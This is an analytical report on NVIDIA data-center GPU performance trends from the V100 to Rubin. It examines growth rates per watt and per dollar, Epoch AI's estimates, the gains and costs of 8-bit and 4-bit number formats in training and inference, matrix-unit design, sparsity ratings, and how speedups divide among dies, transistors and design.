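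### Growth since the first matrix units

A series that starts with the V100 avoids both jumps. A line through the dense 16-bit peaks of the V100, A100, H100, B200, B300 and Rubin gives growth of 48% a year, a doubling every 1.8 years. The result is the same without Rubin. Six chips are a small sample, and the figure includes the step from one die to two. But it is a better guide than either published rate to the recent growth in the rated 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's best chip.

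The rate also depends on which format the analyst holds fixed. Del Sozzo and colleagues left out FP8 and FP4 because halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so trends in those formats would follow the 16-bit trend. The doubling held for the H100 and the B200, but Rubin's dense FP8 peak is 4.4 times its BF16 peak. From the H100 to Rubin, peak speed grew 42% a year in BF16 and 72% a year in FP8.

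### Performance per watt

The same disagreement appears in energy efficiency. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed per watt among each year's top GPUs rose 55% a year, because speed grew 69% and rated power grew 8.6%. Epoch AI reported a lower rate of 40% in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and its *AI energy use* still gives roughly 40%.

Studies that compared FP32 speeds found slower progress. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that efficiency doubled every 3.0 years, or grew 26% a year. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* reports that it doubled every three to four years, or grew 19% to 26% a year.

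The 16-bit rate measured from the V100 is close to those older figures. The V100 is rated at 0.42 trillion operations per second per watt and the B200 at 2.25 trillion, a rise of 27% a year. Efficiency at 16 bits has not improved since then. The B300 manages about 2.05 trillion, and Rubin reaches 2.2 trillion at best, if it draws the 1,800 watts that NVIDIA first announced. NVIDIA has concentrated on smaller formats, and in FP8 Rubin at that power does more than twice as many operations per watt as the B200. All these figures use the power a chip's cooling is designed for, which can differ from what the chip draws on a real workload.

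### Performance per dollar

Price data are weaker than speed data. NVIDIA rarely publishes official prices for its data center GPUs, and large buyers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues found launch prices for only 68 of their 102 chips. Among those, speed per dollar grew 41% a year at 16 bits and 31% at 32 bits, without adjusting for inflation.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate, published with its hardware database, was 30% a year. For leading chips, Epoch AI divided the price of an eight-GPU server by eight and adjusted for inflation, so the price per chip includes a share of the server's other equipment.

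Del Sozzo and colleagues also cite the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, who found that the price of a given amount of GPU speed fell about 24% a year, equivalent to a 32% annual rise in speed per dollar. Baily and colleagues included gaming and laptop GPUs and left out matrix units, so their agreement with Epoch AI is weak evidence about AI chips.

### Epoch AI's 49%

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a web page updated in November 2026, gives a higher current headline rate, with performance per dollar growing 49% a year since 2023. The estimate covers 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and NVIDIA accounts for most of the spending.

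For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by the money spent on them, in 2025 dollars. Chips that sell more therefore count for more, unlike in the other estimates. Epoch AI measures performance as Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak dense throughput times the bit width of the number format.

For most chips, TPP cancels out the effect of the number format. The H100 scores about 15,800 in both BF16 and FP8, because halving the bits doubles the speed. The GB200, the rack version of the B200, scores 40,000 in BF16, FP8 and FP4. The GB300, the rack version of the B300, also scores 40,000 in FP8, but it scores 60,000 in FP4 because its FP4 peak is three times its FP8 peak. Epoch AI puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the P100's performance, which fits the FP4 score.

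Epoch AI publishes spending and performance per dollar by quarter, so anyone can redo the fit with the GB300 rated at 8 bits. The GB300's performance per dollar then drops from 2.33 times the H100's to 1.55 times, below the GB200's 1.76 times. The fitted growth rate falls from 49% to 40% a year.

| Quarter | GB300 share of spending | Average performance per dollar, as published (H100 in 2025 = 1) | With the GB300 rated at 8 bits |
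|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2025 Q1 | 0% | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2025 Q2 | 22% | 1.96 | 1.80 |
| 2025 Q3 | 46% | 2.27 | 1.91 |
| 2025 Q4 | 53% | 2.32 | 1.91 |

The GB300's extra FP4 speed accounts for about a fifth of the gain between the first and last quarters, measured on a logarithmic scale. Buyers who run models in FP4 can use that speed, so 49% is the better figure for them, while 40% is better for buyers who stay at 8 or 16 bits.

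Prices could also distort the trend. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's prices include its large profit margin. Google's TPU v6e therefore appears almost six times as cost-effective as an H100. However, this hardly affects the growth rate, which is 48% when the fit includes only NVIDIA's A100, H100, H200, H20, GB200 and GB300, or 36% with the GB300 rated at 8 bits.

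The short period is a bigger weakness. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The 49% therefore comes largely from one change of chip generation, averaged over three years. Epoch AI calculated its 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% by resampling the twelve quarters, a method that can't show how large the next such change will be or when it will come.

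## How much have smaller number formats added?

Growth measured in a fixed number format leaves out the speed developers gain by switching to shorter numbers. Halving the bits usually doubles the theoretical speed, but developers gain less in practice. Some parts of a network don't work well with short numbers, and a network trained in 4 bits usually performs slightly worse than one trained in 16.

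### Why shorter numbers are cheaper

The work of multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length. In the 2023 slides, Dally listed the energy and chip area of basic operations on an older 45-nanometer process.

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Area (square micrometers) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
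| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit integer addition | 0.1 | 137 |
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 | 36 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 | – |
| Reading 32 bits from separate memory chips | 640 | – |

Going from FP32 to FP16 makes the multiplier 4.7 times smaller, almost exactly what the square rule predicts. The rule applies to the mantissas, because a floating-point circuit multiplies only those and adds the exponents. Counting the leading 1 that the formats don't store, FP32 has 24 mantissa bits and FP16 has 11, and the square of 24/11 is 4.8. An 8-bit integer multiplier is 27 times smaller than the FP32 one and uses about a nineteenth of the energy.

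Halving the bits usually doubles peak throughput. The gain would be four- or fivefold if only multipliers mattered, but an adder shrinks only in proportion to its bits. The circuits that add up products in matrix units hardly shrink, because they use a longer format, usually FP32, even when the numbers being multiplied are short. The energy needed to move data also falls only in proportion to the bits, and fetching one 32-bit number from separate memory takes as much energy as 173 FP32 multiplications.

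NVIDIA's ratings suggest that speed is limited by how many bits the chip's wires can deliver to the multipliers per clock tick. TF32 has the same 10-bit mantissa as FP16 and needs an equally large multiplier, yet matrix units run FP16 twice as fast, probably because a TF32 value takes up 32 bits on its way to the multiplier and an FP16 value takes up 16. BF16 has a shorter mantissa than FP16 but is also 16 bits wide, and it runs at the same speed.

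Chip designers don't always double the speed when they halve the number of bits. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists 8-bit formats at twice the BF16 speed on both the GB200 and the GB300. It lists 4-bit formats at four times the BF16 speed on the GB200 and six times on the GB300. Both chips use four bits here, so the bit count can't explain the GB300's extra factor of 1.5. Six-bit formats run no faster than 8-bit ones.

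The B300 generation also lost speed in INT8 (8-bit integers). Epoch AI lists the B200 at 4,500 trillion INT8 operations per second and Blackwell Ultra, the B300's design, at 160 trillion, which is about a sixteenth of Blackwell Ultra's speed with 16-bit floating-point numbers. NVIDIA presumably cut INT8 circuits to make room for FP4.

### Average speedups and single chips

According to Epoch AI, chips are on average about 6 times as fast in TF32 as in FP32 on ordinary cores, 11 times as fast in 16-bit formats on matrix units, and 13 times as fast in INT8. Epoch AI fits a growth trend to each format and averages the gap between that trend and the FP32 trend, starting around 2016.

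These averages compare different sets of chips. The INT8 series includes small cards for running trained models, such as NVIDIA's Tesla P4, which probably lower its average. Going from 16 bits to 8 therefore seems to add only 18%, although it doubles the speed of most chips that support both. The averages also combine the effect of shorter formats with that of the move to matrix units. The two effects are clearer on individual chips. The speeds below are from Epoch AI, in trillions of operations per second.

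| Chip | FP32, ordinary cores | TF32, matrix units | 16-bit, matrix units | INT8, matrix units | Gain from FP32 to TF32 | Gain from TF32 to INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 | 2x | 4x |
| A100 | 19 | 160 | 310 | 620 | 8x | 4x |
| H100 | 67 | 490 | 990 | 2,000 | 7x | 4x |
| B200 | 62 | 1,100 | 2,200 | 4,500 | 18x | 4x |

Within the matrix units, halving the width of the numbers twice gives a fourfold speedup on every chip. Moving from ordinary cores to matrix units gives a speedup that ranges from 2x on the L4, a small 2023 card, to 18x on the B200, depending on how the designers divided the chip between the two kinds of circuit. On the H100, this move accounts for 59% of the INT8 speedup on a logarithmic scale, and the two halvings account for the other 41%.

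Epoch AI also estimates that the new formats account for about half of the overall improvement since their introduction. That half includes gains from the matrix units, so it overstates the effect of shorter numbers alone.

### Thirty times or 59 times?

Epoch AI put the H100's speedup from FP32 to INT8 at about 30x in its 2023 study and at 59x on the page with the averages above. Sparsity explains the difference. On Dally's H100 slide, INT8 has the same dense and sparse ratings as FP8, and the sparse FP8 rating is 59 times the chip's FP32 speed.

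The 2023 study states that its figures are dense. The newer page's table lists the H100 at 2,000 trillion INT8 operations per second, which again gives 30x, so the 59x must come from the sparse rating. The 30x is the figure to compare with the other speedups on the page.

### How block scaling makes 4 bits usable

Values inside a network vary far more than FP4's range, which ends at 6. Software therefore divides them by a scale factor before rounding and multiplies the scale back in afterwards. With one scale for a whole matrix, a single unusually large value, or outlier, would push most of the others to zero. Block scaling limits the damage by giving each small group of values its own scale:

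> scale = largest absolute value in the block ÷ 6

Blackwell chips run two 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, at the same rated speed. MXFP4, an industry standard, gives each block of 32 values a shared scale, which must be a power of two. NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format, uses blocks of 16 and stores each block's scale in FP8.

Suppose the largest value in a block is 0.9. The ideal scale is 0.15, and NVFP4 can come close to it. The available values are then about 0, 0.075, 0.15 and so on up to 0.9, and an entry of 0.05 becomes 0.075. MXFP4 has to round the scale up to 0.25, so its available values are 0, 0.125, 0.25 and so on up to 1.5. The 0.9 becomes 1.0, the 0.05 becomes zero, and 1.5 goes unused.

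The scales also take up space, so NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per value and MXFP4 uses 4.25. Compared with BF16, NVFP4 shrinks the data by a factor of 3.6 instead of 4.

### Training in 8 bits

Training a model in a short number format is harder than running a finished model in one. During training, each layer needs one matrix multiplication to compute its output and two more to compute gradients, which are used to adjust the weights. Small rounding errors that are always in the same direction can build up over millions of adjustments.

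The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 language model with most matrix multiplications in FP8. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a form of block scaling with larger blocks. Each run of 128 activations (the values passed between layers) shares a scale, as does each 128-by-128 block of weights, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts in higher precision, including the attention operations, the normalization steps and the first and last stages of the network.

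DeepSeek also had to work around the matrix units of the H100 generation, which keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up FP8 products. It copied the partial sums to the ordinary cores after every 128 terms and continued adding in FP32. This protects accuracy, but moving and rescaling the partial sums takes time that the FP8 rating doesn't include.

To test the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, of 16 and 230 billion parameters (weights), on about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, stayed within 0.25% of the loss from training in BF16. DeepSeek considers that difference to be within the random variation between training runs.

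*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), a study of training stability, draws a more skeptical conclusion from the same work. It argues that DeepSeek would not have needed to write custom code if earlier FP8 methods had been stable enough to save money. It calls for tests of whether new FP8 methods match BF16 outside the familiar models and settings for which developers tuned them.

Developers have been slow to adopt new formats. According to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles*, FP16 and BF16 each reached half of new models by about the third year and became the default within five years. Epoch AI expects FP8 to become the standard for training around 2028 if that pattern holds. The H100 launched in 2022 with a rated FP8 speed, so a forecaster who assumes that training has run at that speed since then counts years of gains that most developers did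 not use.

### Training in 4 bits

NVIDIA's 2025 study trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with an FP8 version. Block scaling alone was not enough. NVIDIA added three techniques and kept part of the network in BF16:

- A random Hadamard transform replaces each group of 16 values with sums and differences of them, which spreads an outlier over the whole group.
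- The weights get one scale per 16-by-16 block, so that they round to the same values when the network computes its output and when it computes gradients.
- Stochastic rounding rounds gradients up or down at random. A value of 0.6 becomes 1 with a probability of 20% and 0.5 otherwise, which is correct on average.

Removing any of these made the loss worse. The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run, but the gap grew to slightly above 1.5% near the end. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, and the FP8 model scored 62.62%. The 4-bit model was almost three points worse at coding and more than two points better on multilingual tests. NVIDIA suspects the coding result is due to noise. If so, these benchmarks are too noisy to show how much a 1.5% gap in loss hurts performance.

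Even with better techniques, some layers still need to stay in BF16. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best parts of several published methods and trained two models on a trillion tokens each. The final loss was less than 1.2% above BF16 for the 8-billion-parameter model and less than 0.81% above for the 30-billion-parameter model. When they put every layer of the smaller model in 4 bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. They also found that weaker methods often looked better early in training, and that the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens. Short experiments on small models are therefore weak evidence about 4-bit training.

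Layers left in BF16 limit the speedup. If a share *h* of the arithmetic stays in BF16 and the rest runs *r* times as fast, then:

> overall speedup = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ r)

Agrusa and colleagues kept the last 15% of the network in BF16. If that part also accounts for 15% of the arithmetic, a chip rated four times as fast in FP4 as in BF16 speeds up the matrix multiplications by only 2.8x, and a chip rated six times as fast speeds them up by 3.4x.

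The largest public test so far is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a 550-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. Because a second full run in BF16 would have been very expensive, NVIDIA copied the model at three points during training, continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared the losses. They differed by less than 0.4% on average. This method could understate the harm from 4-bit training, because any lasting damage from earlier in the run would affect both versions. Training also became unstable late in the run, and switching to BF16 did not fix it, which suggests that the number format was not the main cause.

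Researchers are still reducing the losses. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes a correction for outliers that cut the gap from 0.94% to 0.59% on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, though the model was trained on only 60 billion tokens.

Few of these studies measure how much time 4-bit training saves, but *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a report on a small language model, does. Its developers trained in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens and then switched to BF16. Although they left neither the first nor the last layers in higher precision, training ran only about 20% faster than in BF16. By the formula above, that is as if only 22% of the original training time had sped up fourfold. The rest of the time went to work that FP4 does not speed up, such as updating the weights, and to converting numbers between formats.

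### Running finished models in 4 bits

Inference uses only the forward multiplications, so there are no gradients for a smaller format to distort. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares the BF16 (16-bit) and NVFP4 (4-bit) versions of an NVIDIA model. The 4-bit version scored about 0.2 points lower on average across thirteen benchmarks. It did equally well on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and about one point worse on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Its largest drop was from 24.4% to 22.1% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work.

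With a 4-bit model, answers were 9% shorter on Terminal-Bench and 9% longer on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. Longer answers could offset the model's extra speed, but the increase in length was not consistent across benchmarks.

There is a theoretical reason to expect larger losses. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar, Ankner and colleagues trained models in BF16 and then rounded the weights. Rounding did more damage to models trained on more tokens per parameter, perhaps because each weight held more information to lose. In some tests, extra training data made the rounded model worse. But they used small models and a simpler rounding method, and NVIDIA's results show that a modern model can run in 4 bits with little loss.

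### The most economical number of bits

Kumar and colleagues also asked which precision gives the best model for a fixed training budget. They fitted a formula to 465 training runs, in which lower precision acts like a loss of parameters:

> effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

Here N is the actual number of parameters, P is the number of bits, and γ is a fitted constant. The term is cubed because weights, activations and the stored results of attention each lose precision. Training compute is proportional to N × P × the number of tokens, so a developer who halves the bits can train twice as many parameters with the same compute. At 16 bits this is worthwhile, because the term in brackets is almost 1. At very few bits, the effective share of parameters falls faster than the parameter count can grow.

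In their fit, the best precision is 7 to 8 bits. Going below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large to reach the same loss. When developers fix the model's size in advance, as they often do, the best precision rises with the amount of training data. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion.

These results don't rule out 4-bit training. Kumar and colleagues fitted the formula to integer formats on models of modest size, without the later methods for handling outliers. They also assumed that halving the bits doubles the speed. The B300 gains more than that, running FP4 three times as fast as FP8. But overheads reduce the gain, and Kumar and colleagues note that halving the bits usually gives less than twice the speed.

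### What a 4-bit operation is worth

A developer can make up for lost accuracy by training a larger model or using more data. This turns the loss of accuracy into a discount on each operation:

> usable speedup = measured speedup × (operations needed in the old format ÷ operations needed in the new one)

In *Quartet*, Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025) trained models with every linear layer (the ordinary weight multiplications) in MXFP4 and compared them with FP8 models. Each parameter of the 4-bit models was worth 0.64 of an FP8 parameter, and each training token was worth 0.94 of a token in FP8 training. Matching an FP8 model therefore takes 1.56 times as many parameters (1 ÷ 0.64) and 1.06 times as many tokens (1 ÷ 0.94).

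Training operations are proportional to parameters times tokens, so they rise by a factor of 1.66. One 4-bit operation is therefore worth 1 ÷ 1.66, or 0.60, of an FP8 operation. Castro and colleagues measured training speedups of up to about 1.8x over FP8 for the layers of a network. The usable speedup is then up to about 1.8 × 0.60, or 1.08x, which is an 8% gain from a nominal doubling of speed.

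That example is unfavorable to FP4, because its discount comes from models with only 30 million parameters and from MXFP4, the coarser format. NVIDIA's 2025 study compared MXFP4 with NVFP4 by training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The final loss was about 2.5% higher than BF16's with MXFP4 and about 1.5% higher with NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss, so each MXFP4 operation was worth 1 ÷ 1.36, or 0.74, of an NVFP4 operation.

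The same test suggests that closing a gap of one percentage point in loss takes roughly 36% more training. The 8-billion-parameter model of Agrusa and colleagues belongs to the same family and was trained on the same number of tokens. At that rate, closing its 1.2% gap would take about 45% more training, so each operation of their method is worth about 0.7 of a BF16 operation. On a B200, keeping 15% of the network in BF16 reduces the rated gain of 4x to 2.8x, and adjusting for the extra training leaves a usable gain of about 1.9x. On a B300, the usable gain is about 2.4x, compared with a rated gain of 6x.

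By the same method, FP8 training that doubles speed and has DeepSeek's gap of 0.25% gives a usable gain of about 1.85x. Going from 8 bits to 4 would then add almost nothing to the usable training gain on a B200, but nearly 30% on a B300. A gap as small as the one NVIDIA measured for Nemotron 3 Ultra would raise the 4-bit gain on a B200 to about 2.5x. However, the exchange rate probably overstates FP4's gain in such a long run, because each further reduction in loss takes more data than the one before.

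The FP4 rating needs a much smaller reduction for inference. Models score almost the same in 4 bits, so a developer can count nearly the full rating whenever arithmetic limits the speed.

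## How much comes from matrix units, and how much from more silicon and power?

Shorter number formats account for part of the rise in peak speed. The rest comes from matrix units, which do more arithmetic per instruction, and from chips that have more transistors and draw more power. These causes overlap because a bigger matrix unit needs more transistors.

### One instruction for 128 operations

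According to Dally's 2023 slides, fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its operands takes 30 picojoules, 20 times as much energy as a 16-bit multiply-accumulate. The imbalance is far greater on a CPU, where an instruction takes about 250 picojoules and a 16-bit integer addition accounts for only 0.032 picojoules of that.

A matrix instruction incurs the overhead once for many operations. The V100's matrix instruction works on 4-by-4 matrices and does 64 multiply-accumulates, or 128 operations, as Dally, Keckler and Kirk (2021) explain in *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*. An 8-bit instruction that NVIDIA added in 2018 works on 8-by-8 matrices and does 1,024 operations.

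Dally's slide also gives the overhead as a percentage, but the first two percentages are relative to the energy of the arithmetic and the last two are relative to the total. The table shows all four calculated both ways.

| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead on the slide | Overhead ÷ arithmetic | Overhead ÷ total | Total energy per operation (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
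| 16-bit multiply-accumulate | 2 | 1.5 | 2,000% | 2,000% | 95% | 15.8 |
| 16-bit dot product of four pairs | 8 | 6 | 500% | 500% | 83% | 4.5 |
| 16-bit matrix instruction | 128 | 110 | 22% | 27% | 21% | 1.09 |
| 8-bit matrix instruction | 1,024 | 160 | 16% | 19% | 16% | 0.19 |

On the slide, the overhead seems to shrink by a factor of about 90 between the first row and the third. If overhead is defined the same way in both rows, the factor is either 73 or 4.4, depending on which definition is used. The actual saving is the 14-fold drop in energy per 16-bit operation, shown in the last column.

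Designers could make most of that saving only once, because overhead is now about a fifth of a 16-bit matrix instruction's energy. Removing it entirely would improve efficiency by a factor of 1.27. The 8-bit instruction uses about a sixth as much energy per operation as the 16-bit one, but three-quarters of that reduction is in the arithmetic, where the shorter numbers help.

An earlier version of the slide, in *The Future of Computing* (Dally, 2019), lists both percentages in separate columns and gives higher energies for the two matrix instructions, 130 and 230 picojoules. With those figures, energy per 16-bit operation falls by a factor of 12.6, almost the same as the 12.5x that Dally credits to complex instructions in his breakdown of the thousandfold gain. The match may be a coincidence, since dividing 1,000 by his other three factors also gives exactly 12.5.

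The V100's matrix units do 16-bit arithmetic four times as fast as its ordinary cores, a smaller gain than the 14-fold improvement in efficiency. Operations that use less energy leave room in the power budget, but the chip also needs enough multipliers to use that power and enough wiring to supply them with numbers.

### Supplying larger matrix units

NVIDIA added the first matrix units to the V100 only a few months before the design went to the factory, according to *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution* (Patel and Chen, 2025). Since then, NVIDIA has doubled their speed per clock cycle with each new data center generation. Most of the other changes help data reach the units fast enough.

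| Generation | 16-bit operations per processor block per tick | Threads that issue one matrix instruction | Location of the inputs | Location of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (Volta) | 1,024 | 8 | Registers | Registers |
| A100 (Ampere) | 2,048 | 32 | Registers | Registers |
| H100 (Hopper) | 4,096 | 128 | Shared memory; one input can be in registers | Registers |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 8,192 | 1 | Shared memory and tensor memory | Tensor memory |

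A GPU program runs as many parallel threads. Each thread has its own registers, which are small and fast, and many threads in a processor block can use a larger store called shared memory. On the V100 and A100, every number had to pass through registers on its way to the matrix units, and the registers filled up. The H100's matrix units can read inputs directly from shared memory. Blackwell adds 256 kilobytes of tensor memory per processor block, close to the matrix units, to hold the running totals that they update most often.

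Larger instructions also use each number more often. When an instruction multiplies an m-by-k matrix by a k-by-n matrix, it does m × n × k multiply-accumulates on k × (m + n) inputs:

> multiply-accumulates per input = m × n ÷ (m + n)

The V100's programming interface offers an 8 × 8 × 4 instruction, which performs 4 multiply-accumulates per input value. A typical A100 instruction is 16 × 8 × 16, which performs 5.3. The H100's largest 16-bit instruction is 64 × 256 × 16, which performs 51 and keeps a processor block's matrix units busy for 128 ticks. On Blackwell, two neighboring blocks can share one multiplication, and each loads only half of one input matrix.

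The timing of data movement also changed. On the V100, threads copied data from main memory into registers and then into shared memory. The A100 can copy directly into shared memory while the threads do something else, and the H100 has a dedicated circuit for large copies. Overlapping loading with arithmetic saves time because the total is then the longer of the two times instead of their sum. Patel and Chen report that matrix units became so fast that even a short pause between loading and multiplying noticeably reduced performance.

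None of these improvements appears in a peak rating, which depends only on the number of processor blocks, operations per clock cycle and clock speed, but without them programs would fall further below the peak. Larger instructions can also waste capacity on small matrices. A matrix with 65 rows needs two passes of a 64-row instruction, and the second pass handles only one row.

### Why sparsity doubles the rating

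Structured sparsity raises the chip's performance rating without adding multipliers, because the chip skips the two weights in each group of four that are zero. Software stores only the other two weights and their positions, which the matrix unit uses to select the matching inputs.

Storage shrinks by slightly less than half. Each position takes two bits, so four 16-bit weights go from 64 bits to 36.

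Dally and colleagues reported in 2021, before the current generation of large language models, that sparse networks lost no accuracy in vision, translation and language modeling after further training. Patel and Chen say most AI laboratories have since ignored the chips' sparsity feature when running models, apart from Chinese laboratories and some experiments, including work by Meta on its Llama models. They know of no open or closed model that runs faster with sparse FP8 or FP4 weights and loses no accuracy. This is an industry assessment rather than a survey, and laboratories don't always disclose how they run their models.

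The H100's hardware can run single sparse instructions twice as fast as dense ones, but complete matrix multiplications get much less than that speedup. Patel and Chen blame poorly optimized software, the chip's power limit and the difficulty of pruning without losing accuracy.

Blackwell's sparsity rule for FP4 is stricter than the older rule. It divides eight values into four pairs and keeps two whole pairs, which allows only 6 patterns of zeros. The older rule allows 6 patterns in each group of four, or 36 for eight values. Keeping any four of the eight values would allow 70.

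NVIDIA's ratings suggest that dense speed matters more to its customers than sparse speed. The B300's dense FP4 rating is 50% higher than the B200's, but its sparse rating is the same, so only developers who don't use sparsity benefit from the increase.

Some comparisons of Rubin with Blackwell count sparsity only for Rubin. Wccftech gives Rubin a fivefold gain over Blackwell for inference and a 3.5-fold gain for training. The inference figure divides Rubin's sparse rating by Blackwell's dense one, while the training figure compares dense ratings. On its HGX server page, NVIDIA projects that a Rubin server will have ten times the throughput of a B200 server, again using sparse FP4 for Rubin and dense FP4 for the B200. The fairness of that comparison depends on whether Rubin can create the sparsity pattern automatically in most models, as NVIDIA claims.

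### From the H200 to the B300

From the H200 to the B300, the dense peak of the server version rises 2.27-fold at both 8 and 16 bits. The B300 has two dies to the H200's one, so the gain per die is only 14%. On a logarithmic scale, the second die accounts for 84% of the improvement.

The gain per watt is larger, at 1.45x. NVIDIA lists a limit of 700 watts for the H200, and the server maker Supermicro lists 1,100 watts for each B300 in *NVIDIA Blackwell Solutions*, or 1.57x as much power. The rack version of the B300 is faster but less efficient.

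| Change from the H200 | Dense FP8 speed | Power | Speed per die | Speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 in an eight-GPU server | 2.27x | 1.57x | 1.14x | 1.45x |
| B300 in a 72-GPU rack | 2.53x | 2x | 1.26x | 1.26x |

Dividing the speed by both dies and watts would remove part of the gain twice, because the second die uses some of the extra power. A split that avoids this is:

> speed = dies × watts per die × speed per watt

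The server version of the B300 does 2.27 times as much arithmetic as the H200 (2 × 0.79 × 1.45), with twice as many dies, 0.79 times the power per die and 1.45 times the arithmetic per watt. Each B300 die gets 550 watts, 21% less than the H200's single die, but does 14% more arithmetic.

The two B300 versions also show the effect of power alone. The rack version draws 27% more power than the server version and is 11% faster. A chip usually needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage, so the last few percent of speed take the most additional power.

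NVIDIA advertises a 7.5-fold gain for the rack version over the H100 and H200, comparing dense FP4 on the new chip with dense FP8 on the older ones. The shorter format accounts for a factor of 3 and the second die for a factor of 2, which leaves a factor of 1.25 for everything else. The new chip also draws twice as much power as the older ones.

NVIDIA links the two dies at 10 terabytes per second, faster than the chip can read its memory, but there is little independent evidence on how well they work together. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025), a detailed set of tests on the B200, mostly measured one die and left measuring delays between the dies to future work.

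### One doubling, two explanations

Blackwell is 2.27 times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits. Its matrix units do twice as much per processor block, and it has twice as many dies, so it would be at least four times as fast if these two gains multiplied.

The number of processor blocks explains the difference. The complete H100 design has 144 blocks on one die, according to The Next Platform's *Deep Dive Into Nvidia's "Hopper" GPU Architecture*. The complete Blackwell Ultra design has 160 on two dies, or 80 per die. NVIDIA doubled the matrix units in each block but fitted just over half as many blocks on each die.

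The doubling therefore counts as better matrix units if the analyst splits the gains by data-sheet terms, or as more silicon if the analyst splits them by dies. Both are correct, but an analyst can use only one at a time. The split by dies is more useful for a forecast, because NVIDIA could not have fitted so many of the larger blocks on one die with this manufacturing process.

NVIDIA can also make room by removing other circuits. The B200 and B300 designs both have 208 billion transistors, yet the B300 is 50% faster in dense FP4. Tom's Hardware notes that NVIDIA achieved this by reducing performance in INT8 and in FP64, the 64-bit format that scientists use for simulations. NVIDIA's server page lists FP64 speed per GPU as 37 trillion operations per second for the B200 and 1.25 trillion for the B300. This is a real gain for AI developers, but chip makers can't repeat it once those circuits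 are gone.

### What the manufacturing process adds

A newer process fits more transistors into the same area, lowers the energy each one needs to switch, and can allow higher clock speeds. Until about 2005, each shrink also lowered the voltage, so a die full of smaller transistors drew no more power than before. Dally and colleagues note that this ended, although transistors kept shrinking. Density has since improved faster than switching energy, so full-size dies have become hotter. The V100 and H100 dies measure 815 and 814 square millimeters, but the H100 has 3.8 times as many transistors and draws 2.3 times the power.

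| Chip | Process | Dies | Transistors (billions) | Dense 16-bit peak (trillions per second) | Peak per die | Peak per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 12 nm | 1 | 21 | 125 | 125 | 6.0 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 1 | 54 | 312 | 312 | 5.8 |
| H100 | 4N | 1 | 80 | 989 | 989 | 12.4 |
| B300 | 4NP | 2 | 208 | 2,250 | 1,125 | 10.8 |
| Rubin | N3P | 2 | 336 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 11.9 |

4N and 4NP are closely related 4-nanometer processes, which helps explain why speed per die rose so little from the H100 to the B300. Rubin uses a 3-nanometer process and has 62% more transistors than Blackwell, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. It still uses two full-size dies, so the extra transistors come from the new process, and they account for most of its 78% gain at 16 bits. In FP8, Rubin is 3.9 times as fast as the B300, so most of that gain comes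 from its design.

Dense 16-bit speed rose 32-fold, or five doublings, from the V100 to Rubin. One doubling came from adding a second die, three from fitting eight times as many transistors on each die, and one from doubling the arithmetic throughput per transistor.

Nearly all of that last doubling came with the H100. The Next Platform breaks down the chip's advantage over the A100 into a 1.3x higher clock speed, 1.2x as many processor blocks, matrix units that do twice as much per clock cycle, and another 2x from FP8. The first three multiply to about 3.1, close to the actual 16-bit gain of 3.2. The H100 has only 1.5 times as many transistors as the A100, so speed per transistor more than doubled. A factor of 1.3 of this came from the higher clock speed, which the new manufacturing process helped make possible.

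The A100 had 2.6 times as many transistors as the V100 but did slightly less 16-bit arithmetic per transistor. NVIDIA used some of the extra transistors for other purposes, such as enlarging the on-chip cache from 6 to 40 megabytes.

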